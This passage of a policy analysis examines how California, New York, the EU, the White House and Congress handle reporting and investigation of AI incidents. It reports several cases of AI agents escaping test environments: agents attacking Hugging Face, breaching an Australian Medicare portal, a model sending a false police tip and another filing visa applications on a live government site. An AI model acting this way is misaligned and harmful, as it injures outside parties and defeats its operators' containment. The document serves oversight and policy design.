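New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. Both set a 72-hour reporting deadline, shorter than California's, but use essentially the same definition as California, and Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. New York's reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role in the attack. If the attack had qualified, a report would have been due by August 4 under California's deadline and by July 23 under New York's, but it did not qualify, so the shorter deadline would have made no difference.

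Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. The definition is an early example, because two other large states have adopted it with both its strengths and its weakness.

The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 24-hour deadline that ran from discovery would still have left the police uninformed for about two months. Under such a deadline, a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report. Such a deadline would have helped in other cases. After OpenAI discovered that an agent had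 breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox.

SB 53 does little to help an investigator get evidence. A developer that redacts its published safety documents must keep the full versions for five years, but the law does not require developers to preserve incident logs or let outsiders examine them. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The attorneys general of California and other states subpoenaed OpenAI under their general powers to investigate companies, which existed long before these laws.

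### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a broader reporting duty and much stronger powers over evidence. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
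- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines that range from two to 15 days depending on the harm.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but may not have been obliged to. Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but is not binding.

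A larger gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, the duties to test models, secure them and report incidents apply only once a model is on the market. A research model ran about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. On this reading, an AI system could break into other companies for months without triggering any of these duties, as long as its developer did not put it on the market. Legislators probably meant to spare harmless laboratory work and did not expect a laboratory test to harm anyone outside.

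The Commission has not accepted that testing is beyond its reach. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and can now do the following:

- request documents and information, and fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers
- evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code
- require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

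Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

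When METR decided that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was too small, it could only ask for more, whereas the AI Office can fine a company that doesn't comply with its request. But if the companies challenge the research exclusion in court and win, the AI Office may lose this power in the cases that prompted its questions.

The EU's rules still do not require an independent investigation after an incident. As GovAI notes, they also do not require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. The Commission may choose to appoint outside experts, but it mainly examines whether a company broke the law. METR's investigation had less legal authority, but it revealed far more to the public about why the agents behaved as they did.

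### The White House's demand

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test. The main federal law against hacking offers little help, because prosecutors must prove that someone intended to get into a computer without permission. Fischer and Presta write that it is hard to identify anyone with that intention when agents act on their own.

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration tried to fill the gap without a new law. The president created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website. The practice version of the form had failed to load, so the model had found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. The task force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents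 immediately and repair any harm, and called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, but it can influence companies that want government contracts or fear the government's displeasure. This one warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents.

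The next day, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the limits their operator set. The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, and Hoefer adds that it applies even if no outsider is affected. The Hugging Face attack and the visa applications both appear to fit. The document defines near misses separately, and companies can report those too.

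These practices cover evidence far more thoroughly than the state laws do. Companies are meant to preserve it, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause. They are also meant to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. This advice is relevant to OpenAI's decision to restart its tests in July, which METR had no permission to examine. But an investigator cannot force a company to follow the practices.

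On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* adds that officials urged federal agencies to limit, for at least 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, and its account needs confirmation. If it is right, the administration went from calling disclosure an obligation to offering an incentive for it in about five weeks. Advice to agencies does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

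### What Congress could add

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It copies California's deadlines but drops the requirement of death or injury. A critical safety incident would include any loss of control of a frontier model and any failure of the measures meant to reduce its risks. Under this draft, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

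| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Main recipient | Did the Hugging Face attack have to be reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Without undue delay | AI Office | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services | No, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Probably not, had it applied |
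| Federal practices | Voluntary | None that binds | NIST, NSA and CISA | No, though it fits the definition |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Federal AI standards centre | Almost certainly, had it been law |

The draft also comes closest to requiring an independent investigation. Large developers would have to hire private auditors licensed by a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and these auditors would have rights that METR lacked. They could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and their reports would have to describe any important limit on that access. After a critical safety incident, the Center's director could order an extra audit. If auditors withdrew an earlier favourable finding, the developer would have seven days to send the director its planned response, along with the auditor's opinion on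 whether that response was adequate.

The draft has three weaknesses. Developers would choose their own auditors, which risks the leniency that researchers found among auditors in Gujarat, although the Center could revoke a licence. The audit reports would go to the Center, and the public would see only redacted summaries of the findings as a whole. The Center and the reporting rules would expire three years after enactment. Since developers would have up to a year to hire an auditor, the system might operate for only about two years unless Congress renewed it.

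Another clause could undermine the rest of the draft by barring any government from regulating an activity using information that a company gave the Center about it. The draft also requires the Center to refer audit findings to the attorney general for enforcement. Courts might reconcile the two provisions by applying the ban only to voluntary disclosures, but a company facing a penalty would surely argue that it covers required disclosures too.

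U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would create an AI Risk Board to develop technical evaluations and best practices. The board would not examine incidents or compel evidence. Its members would come from federal agencies and from outside government, and some would work for AI developers. The bill gives its strongest power to the National Security Agency, which would get access to each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A company that failed to provide access would have a week to correct the violation before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day. The access requirement would not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was not releasing it.

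Warner's bill would also set up a public database of AI incidents. The bill defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of danger to life, health, property or the environment, a definition that would cover many near misses. But reporting would be voluntary, and officials would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident.

Two other proposals, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are named for a duty to report and a power to shut a system down. Both would be useful, but neither alone gives an investigator any records. Officials who can shut down a system but not study it may also struggle to decide when it is safe to restart.

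A House select committee with subpoena power could start work much sooner than a new agency because it needs only a majority vote in the House. It could summon a company's executives and demand documents about the company's decisions. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, argues that the government should examine systemic failures with regulation in mind, a task that would suit a committee covering several companies. But if a company defied a subpoena, the House would usually need the Justice Department or a court to enforce it. A select committee also expires with the Congress that created it.

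The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Obernolte and Trahan's proposal was still a draft in June, and the published text of Warner's proposal has no bill number, so neither seems close to becoming law.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief in September 2026, addressed to American states as well as the EU. It recommends the following:

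1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
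7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have brought the Hugging Face attack within California's law and closed the EU's gap for unreleased models. The fourth addresses a problem outside researchers faced with the German programmers' website, where they had to identify agents partly from account names. The fifth is probably the cheapest to adopt, and without it a company may routinely delete the logs before an investigator arrives.

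The third would change the most, because it alone would guarantee that someone other than the operator examines a serious incident. Its value would depend on who chose the investigator and whether the investigator could set the questions. A law that let OpenAI pick METR and agree on the scope with it would largely reproduce what happened in August. The seventh would make it easier to judge whether an investigation constrained an operator, because it would provide a dated plan to compare with what the company did.

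Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think rules for the largest developers leave out too much. They cite a June 2026 University of Toronto experiment showing that freely available AI models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Anyone can run such a model on their own machine, so there may be no developer able to notice or report an incident. Their argument supports letting victims and independent researchers file reports as well. The Great American AI Act would allow this, though the Center would not have to review public reports.

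### Objections to compulsory investigation

AI companies have good reasons to protect their secrets. Incident logs can reveal how a company trains its models, and stolen weights could be dangerous as well as valuable. But an investigator can read a document without publishing it, as the NTSB can with manufacturers' trade secrets, or study it on the company's premises, as METR did. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to require secure rooms and penalize leaks, but not to let the company decide what an investigator may see. Every additional reader still adds some risk, which is a reason to keep the team small.

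Candour is harder to secure. A thorough report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer observes that such a report is valuable to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies may respond by writing less down.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. The numbers are invented, except for the $1 million fine, which is California's maximum for one violation. Suppose a company finds an incident that would cost it $5 million in lawsuits if it became public. There is a 20 percent chance that outsiders will discover it anyway, and the company would then pay the fine for not reporting as well. Silence has an expected cost of

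0.20 × ($5 million + $1 million) = $1.2 million,

while reporting costs $5 million. A company that cared only about money would stay silent. To change its mind, the government could raise the fine above $20 million, or offer protection that cut the cost of reporting to below $1.2 million. It could also improve the chance of discovery. At 90 percent, silence would cost $5.4 million, and the company would report even with the small fine. That chance may already be fairly high for attacks on other companies, since victims have their own logs, but it is probably much lower for incidents that stay inside a laboratory.

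Several proposals aim to encourage reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours against legal liability arising from participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a deposit, which they get back gradually if they take part in good faith. American aviation has long offered pilots similar legal protection. They can send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the FAA normally waives its penalty if the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

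That limit matters for AI too. A safe harbour can protect reporting, for instance by keeping the report out of court, while leaving victims free to sue over the harm with other evidence. The law already treats the NTSB's reports this way in lawsuits for damages. If the protection also covered the conduct being reported, a company could escape responsibility for a reckless test by promptly reporting it. The federal advice that Emergent describes limits "regulatory liability" without making clear whether this protects only the reporting or also the conduct.

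The government has too few people who understand advanced AI, but not every incident needs rare skills. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the recent failures to faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If so, an experienced security investigator could explain much of what went wrong. Explaining why the agents tried to get out would still take specialists, but the government could hire them case by case, as the EU can under its own rules. The Great American AI Act would give its Center $100 million a year and let it pay experts more than ordinary civil servants.

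The choice of agency affects the expertise available and how candid companies are. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats whether reports go to a regulator or another government agency as one of the main design questions. A regulator can act on the reports it receives, but companies may tell it less. The Pentagon official designing the federal process has a different conflict of interest, because the military is a large potential customer of the companies that would report to him.

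Political misuse may be the most serious objection. Officials with the power to demand a company's internal messages could use it against a firm that had offended the president, or leak embarrassing material before an election. A select committee answers to the party that controls the House, and the White House task force answers to the president. Officials can also misuse this power by not using it when a friendly company causes harm. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, never investigated the attack it was created to examine.

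Congress could list in a statute the events that must trigger an investigation, give investigators fixed terms and require them to publish their findings. Officials would then have less freedom to pursue an enemy or spare a friend. Recent dismissals at the NTSB and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission show that fixed terms protect less than they used to, so Congress would have to rely more on the automatic trigger and the duty to publish.
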